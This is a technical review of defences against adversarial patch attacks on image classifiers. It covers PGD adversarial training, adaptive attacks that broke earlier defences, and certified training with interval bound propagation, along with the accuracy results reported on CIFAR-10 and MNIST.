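# Training models against a superset of possible perturbations instead of known attacks

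## Adversarial patches and the case for training on a larger set

An adversarial patch is a region of an image whose pixels an attacker has chosen so that a computer-vision model misreads the image. The attacker can print the patch as a sticker and leave it on a table or a road sign, so the attack needs no access to the camera or the computer behind it. To make models withstand patches, researchers can run known attack algorithms and train on the patches they produce. Alternatively, they can train on a larger set that contains every change an attacker could make within stated limits, perhaps along with some that no attacker could make. Training on the larger set could protect against attacks that nobody has invented yet, but this depends on whether the set contains those attacks and on how the training procedure uses it.

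### What the attacker chooses

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, a grid of pixel values between 0 and 1, and returns a label such as "banana". Its output depends on adjustable numbers called the parameters θ. Training adjusts θ to reduce a loss L(θ, x, y), which is small when the classifier gives high probability to the correct label y and large when it gives high probability to a wrong one. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over a collection of labelled images. After this training, many images that the classifier labels correctly still have altered versions that it mislabels. These altered versions are called adversarial examples, and people often can't tell them from the originals.

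Most early work considered only attackers who made changes too small to see. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped that limit and replaced part of the image. They pasted a patch into many training images at random positions, scales and rotations, and adjusted its pixels by gradient steps to raise the average log-probability of a chosen label. The finished patch worked in scenes they had not used to make it. The standard network VGG16 classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence once the printed patch was on the table. Brown and colleagues concluded that defending only against small perturbations is insufficient, because an attacker who does not mind being noticed has no reason to keep the changes small.

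A patch attacker chooses the patch's content and location and, within limits, its size and shape. Content offers by far the most options. Images in CIFAR-10, a common benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, are 32×32 pixels. A 5×5 square fits into such an image in 784 positions, but its 75 colour values, at 256 levels each, allow roughly 10^180 different patches. That is too many to list, so any defence meant to cover them all needs a description of the set.

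Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, give a convenient one. Let r be a mask the size of the image, with 0 at every pixel inside the patch and 1 everywhere else, and let R be the collection of masks the attacker may use. The threat set for an image x is then

T(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′ : r ∈ R, x′ any image }

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The formula keeps the original image outside the patch and takes the attacker's pixels inside it. Location, size and shape are all in R, and content is in the free choice of x′. Much of the literature lets R hold every position of a single square of known size.

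The set contains the original image, because the attacker may fill the patch with the pixels that were already there. As Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, it also contains every smaller or irregular patch that fits inside the square, so a guarantee for squares covers those shapes as well. It does not contain a patch one pixel wider, or two patches at once, unless the defender adds them to R.

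### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the objective that most later work starts from:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ ∈ T(x) of L(θ, x′, y) ]

Here E is the average over labelled images. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the most damaging member of the threat set, and the trainer solves the outer minimum. Mądry and colleagues studied a different threat set, in which every pixel may move by at most a small amount ε, but the formula works for any set. It is useful because it doesn't depend on a particular attack algorithm. If the worst loss over T(x) is small enough, nothing in T(x) changes the label, however the attacker searches.

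Nobody can compute that inner maximum exactly for a large network, so adversarial training puts a search in its place. The usual one is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point of the allowed set and repeats the update

x(t+1) = Π [ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ]

The gradient ∇L gives the direction in pixel space that raises the loss, α is the step size, and Π returns the result to the allowed set. For a patch in a fixed place, Π keeps pixels outside the patch at their original values and clips those inside to the range 0 to 1. The attacker searches over locations separately.

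Mądry and colleagues tested how well PGD searches for the worst perturbation by restarting it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, which is decent evidence that other gradient methods would do little better. As they acknowledged, this does not rule out an isolated point with a much higher loss. The guarantee applies only to the true maximum, so a network that PGD fails to fool has passed a hard test but has not been proven robust. In practice the test has held up well. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reviews defences and counts adversarial training among the few that survive determined attack, but notes that it scales poorly with model size, reduces accuracy on ordinary images and does not carry over from one threat set to another.

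### Defences that fitted the attacks of their day

Many patch defences only targeted a visible trait of the patches that existing attacks produced. Chiang and colleagues tested two of them on ImageNet, a large photo dataset. Local Gradient Smoothing, which Naseer and colleagues published in 2019, exploits the sharp changes between neighbouring pixel values inside adversarial patches. It multiplies each pixel by one minus a scaled measure of the local change, which flattens busy regions. Digital Watermarking, which Hayes published in 2018, computes how strongly each pixel affects the loss and masks out dense clusters of influential pixels.

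Chiang and colleagues first attacked the classifiers without the defences, using an iterative gradient method closely related to PGD. They then ran the resulting images through the defences and roughly reproduced the good results that Naseer and Hayes had reported. Next, they designed the attack to take the defences into account. For Local Gradient Smoothing, they included the smoothing step in the gradient calculation, so that each change to the patch accounted for its effect. The masking step in Digital Watermarking has no usable gradient, so they ran it normally in the forward pass and treated it as if it did nothing when computing gradients backwards, a standard technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. The table gives the share of attacked images that the classifiers still labelled correctly.

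| Defence | Attack accounts for the defence | 42×42 patch | 52×52 patch | 60×60 patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Gradient Smoothing | No | 78% | 75% | 71% |
| Local Gradient Smoothing | Yes | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| Digital Watermarking | No | 56% | 49% | 45% |
| Digital Watermarking | Yes | 13% | 8% | 5% |

These attackers were not strong. The smallest patch covered about 2% of the image, and Chiang and colleagues allowed patches only in the corners.

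In their CIFAR-10 results with 5×5 patches, Digital Watermarking reached 59.3% accuracy under an attack that ignored the defence, but only 45.3% on images with no patch. The defence always removes something, and when there is no patch it removes part of the object. True robust accuracy cannot exceed accuracy on untouched images, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The 59.3% score was therefore a sign that the attack was much weaker than it could have been. When the attack took the defence into account, accuracy fell to 15.6%.

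Attacks of this kind are called adaptive. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one built after the defence has been fully specified, using knowledge of the defence and restricted only by the threat set. Testing against adaptive attacks has since become normal, but it has not reliably shown whether a defence is robust. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, attacked thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, although nearly all had come with some adaptive evaluation. Several of these defences included adversarial training but used a weak attack to generate the examples, and the resulting models did not resist stronger attacks. Some were less robust than adversarial training alone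 would have made them.

In *AutoAdvExBench* (March 2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues counted more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis had shown to be ineffective. They also had language-model agents write the attacks, and the best agent at the time succeeded on 21% of real defence implementations. Tramèr and colleagues' 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong.

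Patch defences have fared no better than other defences. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared eleven of them on models that locate objects in a scene, and found that adaptive attacks could still beat many. Local Gradient Smoothing failed when the attacker added a term to the loss that favoured smooth patches. They also found that defences trained on a narrow range of patches can overfit to that range. An attacker may not even need to study the defence. *IAP* (2025) describes nearly invisible patches whose position and content the attacker optimises on the undefended model. These patches succeeded every time against SAC, a defence that finds and erases patches, while the best older attack in the comparison succeeded 11.6% of the time.

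*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (2026) treats an attacker who does not know the defence as weaker but more realistic than an adaptive one. That is probably right for some deployments, and it is a reason to care less about adaptive attackers there. But the defender cannot control whether the defence stays secret, and the *IAP* result suggests that secrecy would not have been enough anyway.

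### Why a larger set helps

The alternative is to stop guessing which attacks will come and bound the damage that any of them could do. Suppose S(x) is a set that contains T(x). Then

max over S(x) of L ≥ max over T(x) of L

because the worst member of T(x) is also a member of S(x). The inequality is elementary, and the whole approach rests on it. With the usual cross-entropy loss, for instance, a loss below log 2 (about 0.69) means that the classifier gives the correct label more than half the probability. If a trainer can show that the loss stays below that level everywhere in S(x), it does so everywhere in T(x), and no attack within the threat set changes the label. Such a set S is a superset, or outer approximation, of the threat set.

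Enlarging the set of perturbations can make the problem easier, because T(x) has a complicated shape once a network has processed it, while S can have a simple one. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) considers small changes to every pixel. The final-layer outputs that these changes can produce form a non-convex region. Wong and Kolter enclosed it in a convex region, over which finding the worst case is a linear program, and trained the network on an efficiently computed bound on that worst case. On MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, their classifier had a provable error below 5.8% against every perturbation of up to 0.1 per pixel. Interval bounds for patches apply the same idea with simpler enclosures.

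A superset can also be a set of images, such as all those an attacker can produce by changing any four pixels. This set includes every change a 2×2 patch can make, along with many scattered changes, so a proof of robustness to any four-pixel change also covers the patch. Chiang and colleagues trained networks against both. On MNIST, provable accuracy was 90.8% for four free pixels and 91.5% for the 2×2 patch, so the larger set lowered it by only 0.7 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 31.2% and 41.6%, but the gap is not all due to the larger set because the networks also differed.

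The inequality holds in only one direction, so a high loss somewhere in S(x) may come from a member that no attacker could produce. Wong and Kolter's method therefore flags some harmless inputs along with all the adversarial ones. Training on S(x) also lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary images, because it is trained to resist impossible ones as well.

### Samples and averages

A defence can be described as training on a superset and still lack the guarantee that a true superset provides. The simplest case is when S is a finite set of sampled or generated patches. This surrogate set does not contain the threat set. If an attacker could make every patch in S, then S lies inside the threat set and the inequality reverses, so the worst loss over S is at most the worst loss over T(x). A low loss on S then does not limit the loss an attacker can cause.

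In *Embodied Active Defense*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) train on patches of uniformly random pixels and argue that the set will include the adversarial patches as the number of samples goes to infinity. But training uses a finite number of samples, which can miss rare harmful patches. If one patch in a billion is harmful, a million independent draws have about a 99.9% chance of including none. Patches from PGD are a better sample because PGD searches for high loss, but they are still only a sample of the possible patches.

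The guarantee can also disappear when S does contain the threat, if training minimises the average loss over S in place of the worst. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, write the average-case objective as

min over θ of E [ E over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

with the perturbation δ drawn at random from the allowed set. Compared with the min-max objective, an average has taken the place of the inner maximum. Suppose the loss is zero except on a fraction q of the perturbations, where it equals M. The worst case is M and the average is qM, which training can make as small as it likes by shrinking q while the attacker's best option stays exactly as good. The objective in *Embodied Active Defense* has this form as well, since it adds up the loss over patches.

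Robey and colleagues measured the difference on CIFAR-10, letting every pixel move by up to 8/255. Their perturbations cover the whole image, so the results bear on patches only by analogy. A network trained on random perturbations classified 91.15% of randomly perturbed images correctly, but only 1.08% of images perturbed by PGD. A network trained without perturbations scored 91.31% and 1.25% on the same tests, so training on random perturbations gave no protection against PGD, even though both kinds of perturbation came from the same set. A network trained on PGD perturbations scored 84.15% and 47.07%.

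Robey and colleagues argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare events and lowers accuracy on clean images, where the PGD-trained network scored 84.38% against 94.38% for ordinary training. Their own method asks for correct answers on most perturbations. It produced a classifier that, for 88.55% of test images, was right on at least 99% of random perturbations, against 82.32% for the PGD-trained network. Under PGD, the same classifier's accuracy was 0.71%. Their method seems the better choice for sensor noise or bad weather, which are not designed to cause errors, but an attacker can search for the remaining 1% of perturbations and use them to fool the classifier.

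### What "attack-agnostic" can mean

Authors often describe defences as "attack-agnostic", but the claims they make with the phrase vary widely in strength. *Embodied Active Defense* uses it to mean that no attack algorithm was used in training. This describes how Wu and colleagues trained the model but doesn't establish what the model can withstand.

Others mean that the defender needs no advance knowledge of the patch's size, shape or location, and usually write "patch-agnostic". Some patch-agnostic defences don't train on any set of patches. *Concept-Based Masking* (Mehrotra, Bhusal and colleagues, 2025) blurs the regions that most influence the classifier's decision, and *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (Wang, Ni and colleagues) locates the patch and paints over it. Testing is needed to show whether these detect-and-remove methods work against an attacker who knows them, and Mehrotra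 and colleagues leave that to future work.

The strongest claim is a proof that covers every attack in the threat set. Xiang and colleagues prove that, for certain images, *PatchCleanser* returns the right label against any attacker within the limits, including one with full knowledge of the defence and the model's parameters. *PatchCleanser* is not patch-agnostic, however, because the defender must supply a conservative estimate of the patch size. Zheng and colleagues criticise certified defences for depending in this way on a fixed size and number of patches. The word "agnostic" is therefore ambiguous, since a defence can be agnostic in one of these senses and not in another.

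### Clean, empirical and certified accuracy

Three measures recur in this literature. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model gets right with its defence running. Empirical robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under the attacks the evaluators tried. Certified accuracy is the share it provably gets right under every perturbation in the threat set. Some authors instead report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim.

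What one would like to know is none of these. It is the true robust accuracy, the share of images that would survive the best possible attack in the threat set. The attacks in an evaluation are only some of those available, so a better one can push the empirical figure down and the truth lies at or below it. Certification errs the other way. An image counts only if the proof goes through, and a proof over a superset can fail on an image that no real attack could break, so the truth lies at or above the certified figure. Hence

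certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy

For networks trained with interval bounds against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, Chiang and colleagues report clean accuracy of 33.9%, empirical robust accuracy of 29.1% and certified accuracy of 24.9%. True robust accuracy should lie between the last two figures, but this range is imprecise because they computed the empirical figure on 400 random images, which alone gives it a standard error of about two points. Undefended networks scored 66.5% on clean images and 0.4% under attack. True robust accuracy cannot exceed the empirical figure, so the 0.4% is enough to show that these networks are not robust, even without a certificate. When the empirical figure is high and there is no certificate, as with Local Gradient Smoothing at 78%, true robust accuracy could be anywhere between zero and that figure.

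## Interval bounds that cover every patch at every location

After breaking Local Gradient Smoothing and Digital Watermarking, Chiang and colleagues proposed the first patch defence with a proof. It computes limits on how far any patch could move the network's output, without searching for a harmful patch. Training then adjusts the network until even the worst output within those limits gives the right label. The limits come from interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) to defend against attackers who change every pixel slightly.

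Gowal and colleagues begin with an example of why searching for adversarial images with PGD is not enough. They ran PGD on a handwritten eight, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, and the network still classified the worst image it found as an eight. An exhaustive search of the same set of perturbed images then found one that the network classified as a two.

### Intervals for one patch location

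Suppose for now that the defender knows where the patch is. Each pixel inside the patch gets the interval [0, 1], since the attacker can give it any value in that range. Each pixel outside keeps its original value, so its lower and upper bounds are equal. Together the intervals form a box in the space of images. This box contains every image the attacker could make by placing a patch there, so two bounds per pixel are enough to cover the roughly 10^180 possible contents of a 5×5 patch.

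IBP carries the box through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer, such as a convolution, multiplies its inputs z by a matrix of weights W and adds a constant b. Gowal and colleagues describe each input interval by its centre μ and its radius r, which is half its width, and compute

μ′ = Wμ + b

r′ = |W| r

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The output then lies between μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The centre passes through the layer like an ordinary image. The radius needs absolute values because the attacker can push each input in whichever direction does more harm, so the effects add up and never cancel.

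Between the linear layers, most of these networks have ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A larger input to a ReLU never gives a smaller output, so IBP simply applies the unit to both ends of the interval:

lower′ = max(0, lower)

upper′ = max(0, upper)

The whole calculation takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, so it is practical to repeat at every training step.

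The last layer gives each label a score, and the network chooses the label with the highest one. For a wrong label y, the margin is the score of the correct label minus the score of y. IBP gives a lower bound on it:

margin for y ≥ lower(score of the correct label) − upper(score of y)

If this bound is positive for every wrong label, no patch at that location can change the classification.

The bound is safe because the box at each layer contains every set of values that a real patch could produce there, but the box also contains sets that no patch could produce. Suppose a pixel p ranges over [0, 1] and two units compute p and 1 − p. Their sum is always 1, but IBP gives each unit the interval [0, 1] without tracking that both depend on the same pixel, so it bounds the sum between 0 and 2. At the input, the box matches almost exactly what the attacker can do at that location. The method's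 superset comes from the impossible sets of values that appear as the box moves through the layers.

Gowal and colleagues remove some of these extras at the last layer. Suppose a hidden value h lies in [0, 1], the correct label scores h + 0.5 and a wrong label scores h, so the true margin is always 0.5. Bounding the scores separately subtracts the highest wrong score from the lowest correct one, which gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the proof fails even though the correct label always scores higher. If the defender subtracts the two formulas first, h cancels and the bound is 0.5. Chiang and colleagues also subtract first in all their experiments.

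### All locations, and the training loss

An attacker can choose where to put the patch, so a proof for one location is not worth much. Chiang and colleagues build a separate box for each location l, pass every box through the network, and keep the smallest margin bound for each wrong label:

m(y) = min over l of m(y, l)

Covering every location of a 5×5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image takes 784 boxes. The defender certifies the image if m(y) is positive for every wrong label y.

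To train the network, they put these worst-case margins into the usual cross-entropy loss in place of the ordinary scores. Written out, the loss for one image is

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−m(y)))

with the sum running over the wrong labels. The ordinary loss on any patched version of the image has the same form, but with the actual margins, which are never smaller than the bounds. L is therefore at least as large as the loss that any patch could cause, and a value below log 2 again certifies the image.

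Minimising L directly is unstable, so Chiang and colleagues start with intervals of zero width, which amounts to ordinary training, and widen them gradually. On CIFAR-10, the intervals reach full width after 121 of the 200 passes through the training data. Gowal and colleagues found that their threat set also required a gradual schedule, and that networks trained this way adapt until the loose interval bounds become fairly tight.

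There is little theory on when this works. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* that IBP training reaches zero training error for a wide enough two-layer network when the allowed change to each pixel is small enough. If the allowed change exceeds a certain size, their analysis gives no guarantee for a network of any width. Patch pixels have the widest possible intervals, so the theorem gives no guarantee for patches, and the evidence that the method works on them is experimental.

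### A three-pixel example

In a toy example, an image has three pixels, (0.8, 0.6, 0.9), and two possible labels. The network is a single linear layer whose margin is the weighted sum of the pixels, with weights (1.0, −0.5, 0.8). On the clean image the margin is 0.80 − 0.30 + 0.72 = 1.22, which is positive, so the network classifies it correctly. The attacker may replace any one pixel.

For a patch on the first pixel, the centres are (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) and the radii are (0.5, 0, 0). The centre of the margin is 0.50 − 0.30 + 0.72 = 0.92 and its radius is 1.0 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the lower bound is 0.42. The attacker reaches this bound by setting the pixel to 0. The table lists this result and the others.

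| Pixels the attacker controls | Worst image | Lowest margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.8, 0.6, 0.9) | 1.22 |
| First | (0, 0.6, 0.9) | 0.42 |
| Second | (0.8, 1, 0.9) | 1.02 |
| Third | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.50 |
| All three at once | (0, 1, 0) | −0.50 |

The smallest margin over the three locations is 0.42. It is positive, so the image is certified against every one-pixel patch. The training loss is log(1 + exp(−0.42)), or about 0.51, which is below log 2.

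In the last row, the defender uses a single box covering all three locations to save computation. For the same network, the bound drops to −0.50 and the loss rises to 0.97, so the prediction is no longer certified. The failure comes from the image (0, 1, 0), which an attacker with a one-pixel patch cannot produce.

### Why the boxes have to stay separate

In the example, each location gives a box that is wide in only one direction, so the three boxes are line segments that cross at the original image. Their union is exactly the threat set. The smallest single box that contains all three is the entire cube of possible images.

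In a full-size image, too, every pixel lies inside some patch location, so a single box over all locations has to give every pixel the interval [0, 1]. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) makes this point about attackers who can change a few pixels anywhere in the image. To pass the test with a single box, a network would have to give every possible image the same label. The method therefore uses a union of boxes, passes each one through the network, and only then takes the minimum.

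Chiang and colleagues tested a variant called bound pooling, which passes each location's box through the first layer separately and then merges the boxes of neighbouring locations for the remaining layers. On MNIST with 5×5 patches, a four-layer convolutional network that kept all the boxes separate reached 90.0% clean accuracy and 59.7% certified accuracy. Merging groups of four locations lowered these to 85.2% and 54.2%, and merging groups of sixteen lowered them to 70.4% and 38.3%. Training time fell only from 16.3 hours to 10.2. Even neighbouring locations, whose boxes should be similar, differ enough that merging them loses too much accuracy for the time it saves.

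A single bound can cover every location at once, at least for the first layer, because the output of a linear layer is a sum and each pixel contributes separately to the worst case. In the example, an attacker can reduce the margin by at most 0.80 through the first pixel, 0.20 through the second and 0.72 through the third. If the attacker can change any one pixel, the worst margin is 1.22 − 0.80 = 0.42, which matches the earlier answer without needing a separate box for each location. If the attacker can change any two, it is 1.22 − 0.80 − 0.72 = −0.30, so the image is not robust to that attack. Chiang and colleagues used this kind of bound against few-pixel attacks, and Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen generalised it and proved that it is exact for a linear function.

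The interval bound is exact only for the first layer. Each unit's interval assumes that the attacker chose the worst pixels for that unit, but those pixels are usually harmless to other units. The bounds for later layers therefore allow for attacks on all the units at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested the bound on its own with a single free pixel, on the first 100 test images. It certified 94 of the 97 images that an exact method had found to be robust for a fully connected MNIST network, but none of 61 for a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, even though they used a tighter method than IBP for the later layers.

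Training makes a large difference to this. Chiang and colleagues trained networks on the few-pixel bound and certified 40.0% of CIFAR-10 images against one free pixel and 25.6% against ten. Their best networks for this bound were fully connected. With four free pixels on MNIST, switching to a convolutional network with 3×3 filters reduced certified accuracy from 90.8% to 75.9%. A 3×3 filter covers only nine pixels, so four free pixels are nearly half of its input, and the bound allows the attacker to change that many at every filter position at once.

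### Training on every location or on a few

Passing 784 boxes through the network for every image at every training step takes a lot of compute. Chiang and colleagues call this all-patch training and compare it with two methods that use less.

Random-patch training draws a few locations at random at each step and takes the minimum margin over them. The loss no longer bounds the worst case, because the sample may miss the worst location. At each sampled location, the full box still covers every possible patch content, so training samples only the position. This is a much milder approximation than sampling the patch's pixels, since there are far fewer positions than contents.

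Guided-patch training uses a second network to choose the locations. For each wrong label, only one location gives the minimum margin, so a few boxes would be enough if those locations were known in advance. Chiang and colleagues train the second network to predict, from the image, the margin for every label at each of the 784 locations. They then draw one location for each label, with probabilities that depend on these predictions, and pass the ten resulting boxes through the classifier. They use the computed margins to train the classifier and to correct the second network's predictions.

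Neither shortcut affects the validity of the certificates, because a certificate concerns the finished network and one particular image, regardless of how the network was trained. To certify a test image, Chiang and colleagues check all 784 locations. If sampling during training left the network vulnerable at some location, the check fails there and the image counts as uncertified, which lowers certified accuracy.

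### What the networks achieved in 2020

The table gives results for 5×5 patches, which cover about 2.4% of a CIFAR-10 image. Except in the last row, the results are averages over three small networks, one fully connected and two convolutional.

| Locations used at each training step | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, random | 43.6% | 6.1% | 0.6 |
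| 5, random | 39.0% | 14.6% | 0.7 |
| 10, random | 38.8% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| 10, guided | 37.9% | 18.8% | 3.7 |
| All 784 | 33.5% | 22.0% | 45.8 |
| 20, random, larger network | 47.8% | 30.3% | 15.4 |

Among the small networks, each increase in coverage raises certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy. A four-layer convolutional network was the best of the three under all-patch training, and the slightly higher figures given earlier are from that network.

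The averages in the first row combine very different results. With one random location per step, the four-layer network reached 11.0% certified accuracy and the fully connected network only 0.1%. Weight sharing may explain part of this gap, since a convolutional network uses the same weights everywhere and what it learns at one location should help at others. It can't be the whole explanation, because on MNIST the fully connected network did best of the three under the same training.

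Training on ten random locations took less than 2% of the computing time of all-patch training and lowered certified accuracy by only 3.4 percentage points. Chiang and colleagues used some of the time saved to train a larger network with five convolutional layers and 17 million parameters. Training it on all locations would have taken about 15 days, which was more computing time than they had. Training it on twenty random locations took 15.4 hours, and it beat every small network on both measures. The best certificates in the paper therefore came from a network that never trained on all of an image's locations at once. For a fixed amount of computing time, training a larger network on some locations worked better than training a smaller one on all of them, provided that the final check covered every location.

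The case for guided training is weaker. Chiang and colleagues write that it consistently outperforms random training by a slim margin, and their averages for the small networks support this. But guided training did worse on the larger network with 5×5 patches, where twenty guided locations gave 29.6% certified accuracy in 23.8 hours and twenty random ones gave 30.3% in 15.4 hours. With 2×2 patches, guided training was ahead, by 51.9% to 50.8%.

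All of these networks lose a lot of clean accuracy. The larger architecture classifies about 89% of CIFAR-10 images correctly when trained normally, and the defence lowered that by about 41 percentage points while certifying 30.3% of images. Much of this loss comes from loose bounds in deep networks rather than from the patches themselves. The certified accuracy was still in line with IBP results against other perturbations at the time. Gowal and colleagues certified about 32% of CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 8/255 in every pixel.

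MNIST is far easier. Against 2×2 patches, all-patch training certified 91.5% of images with a clean accuracy of 98.5%, as good as an undefended network. Against 5×5 patches, clean accuracy fell to 92.0% and certified accuracy to 60.4%. Sampling locations instead of covering them all also hurt more than it did with 2×2 patches, giving a certified accuracy of 24.1% with one random location per step and 49.6% with ten. The smaller patch made less difference on CIFAR-10, where all-patch training of the small networks reached 50.9% clean and 39.9% certified accuracy with 2×2 patches.

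### Patches of other shapes

Real stickers are not always square, so Chiang and colleagues took networks they had trained on squares and certified them, without further training, against other shapes with about the same number of pixels. The table shows certified accuracy for shapes of 25 pixels.

| Dataset | Square | Rectangle | Line | Diamond | Parallelogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 30.3% | 25.1% | 29.0% | 30.1% | 30.7% |
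| MNIST | 59.7% | 50.9% | 32.4% | 53.6% | 55.2% |

They describe this as surprisingly good transfer. That is fair for CIFAR-10, where the largest drop is about five points, and some of the rectangles had slightly more pixels than the square. It is too generous for MNIST, where the number of certified images fell by almost half for a 25-pixel line, which nearly spans the 28-pixel-wide image.

A line of 25 pixels does not fit inside a 5×5 square, so a certificate for squares does not cover it. For each new shape, Chiang and colleagues built new boxes, one for every position of that shape, and ran the check again. The training carried over to the new shapes, but each shape needed its own proof. A network certified only against squares would probably cope with a long thin sticker, but this is not guaranteed.

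### Interval certificates since 2020

Chiang and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to scale to ImageNet. The number of boxes grows with the area of the image. A 32×32 patch fits into a 224×224 image at 37,249 locations, and each location needs its own pass through a much larger network. The table above shows first results, which other patch certificates surpassed within a year.

*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places IBP at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training. But the stronger defences later developed for patches, including those that cover the image with masks, do not start from pixel intervals.

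*Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (Metzen and Yatsura, 2021) introduces BagCert, which classifies an image by adding up votes from small overlapping windows. Its best CIFAR-10 model uses 1,024 windows of 7×7 pixels, each of which gives every label a vote of 0 or 1. A 5×5 patch can touch at most 11×11 = 121 windows. To certify an image, BagCert assumes that every window the patch touches votes for a wrong label and against the correct one, and checks whether the correct label still has more votes than the wrong one. If it does for every wrong label and every patch location, no 5×5 patch can change the result.

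This is a superset argument too, because it allows for many vote patterns that no real patch could cause. Chiang and colleagues put the widest interval on the patch's pixels, which the attacker fully controls, and let the uncertainty grow through every layer. Metzen and Yatsura instead give the attacker full control of a limited number of votes, putting the widest interval near the end of the network, where no layers remain to enlarge the uncertainty.

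BagCert reached 86% clean and 60% certified accuracy against 5×5 patches on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.8% and 30.3% for IBP. It needs one pass through the network per image, so certifying all 10,000 test images took 43 seconds. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed at 40% or more for rectangles of 24 pixels with any proportions. On ImageNet, it certified 22.9% of images against patches covering about 2% of the image. Metzen and Yatsura suggest in a footnote that IBP could replace their crude assumption about the votes with a tighter one, but this would require extra passes.

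Other work tightens the proofs for existing networks instead of training networks to be easy to certify. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same [0, 1] intervals for a patch at one location. Its program, PREMAP2, replaces each ReLU that could be on or off with linear upper and lower bounds, which are tighter than IBP's boxes and yield a region of patch contents that is provably safe. It then splits the problem by whether a chosen ReLU is on or off and repeats the calculation for each case, so the safe region grows as the splitting continues.

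PREMAP2 estimates what share of all possible patch contents it has proved safe. Björklund and colleagues tested it on convolutional networks for traffic signs, house numbers and CIFAR-10, with patches from 3×3 to 6×6 pixels and a limit of ten minutes per problem. They placed each patch at one random position, whereas Chiang and colleagues check every position. Even when the share proved safe is high, an attacker can still search the remaining patches for one that works.

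The few-pixel problem can be solved exactly, but slowly. Giving each choice of three pixels in an MNIST image its own box would take about 80 million boxes. CoVerD, a verifier that Shapira and co-workers published in 2024, uses fewer, larger boxes. It chooses groups of up to 200 pixels so that every choice of attacked pixels falls inside at least one group, tries to prove each group safe, and breaks up any group where the proof fails. When Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added their few-pixel bound to CoVerD, CoVerD verified its hardest robust cases between 1.24 and 7.07 times as fast, though these could still take hours per image on eight GPUs. *FocusBranch* (2026) also adds up the largest pixel contributions, within a search that splits the problem into smaller ones.

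The newest work on patches tries to do without a list of locations. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) divide the image into separate blocks of pixels and let the attacker change a limited number of them, each by a total of at most ε. In the simplest case, the attacker may change only one block. They relax this limit by requiring only that the sizes of the changes in all the blocks add up to at most ε. The attacker may then spread the change over several blocks, which a real one could not do. The relaxed set is the smallest convex set that contains all the one-block attacks. It needs no separate calculation for each location, and it excludes many changes that the single box would allow, such as a change of size ε in every block at once.

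On MNIST digits shrunk to 5×5 pixels, allowing a full-sized change in every block raised the estimated damage by 92.82% on average, compared with a calculation that treats the choice of block exactly. The shared budget raised it by 0.34%. At least in very small networks, then, it is possible to avoid the single-box failure in the three-pixel example without checking each location separately.

On full-sized MNIST digits, the shared-budget method verified 91% of 100 test images for a small, adversarially trained network, compared with at most 70% for earlier verifiers. This comparison somewhat favors the shared-budget method, because the earlier verifiers were designed for changes to the whole image. On a larger network without adversarial training, two of the earlier verifiers did better, verifying 84% compared with 69% for the shared-budget method.

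These results do not yet replace the work of Chiang and colleagues. Nakagawa and colleagues tested only fully connected networks, with at most three hidden layers of 100 units. Their blocks have four pixels and fixed positions, so a 2×2 sticker that straddles a boundary counts as an attack on two or four blocks. The attacker can change the pixels in a block only slightly, with ε between 0.02 and 0.30, whereas a real sticker can be any colour.

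## How loose bounds cost clean accuracy, and attempts to tighten them

The best network that Chiang and colleagues trained against 5×5 patches classified 47.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with about 89% after ordinary training. Researchers have studied such drops in accuracy mostly for a different threat set, in which the attacker may change every pixel by at most ε. On CIFAR-10, ε is usually 2/255 or 8/255, which is two or eight steps on the 256-level scale of pixel values. As with a patch at one known location, impossible values appear only inside the network.

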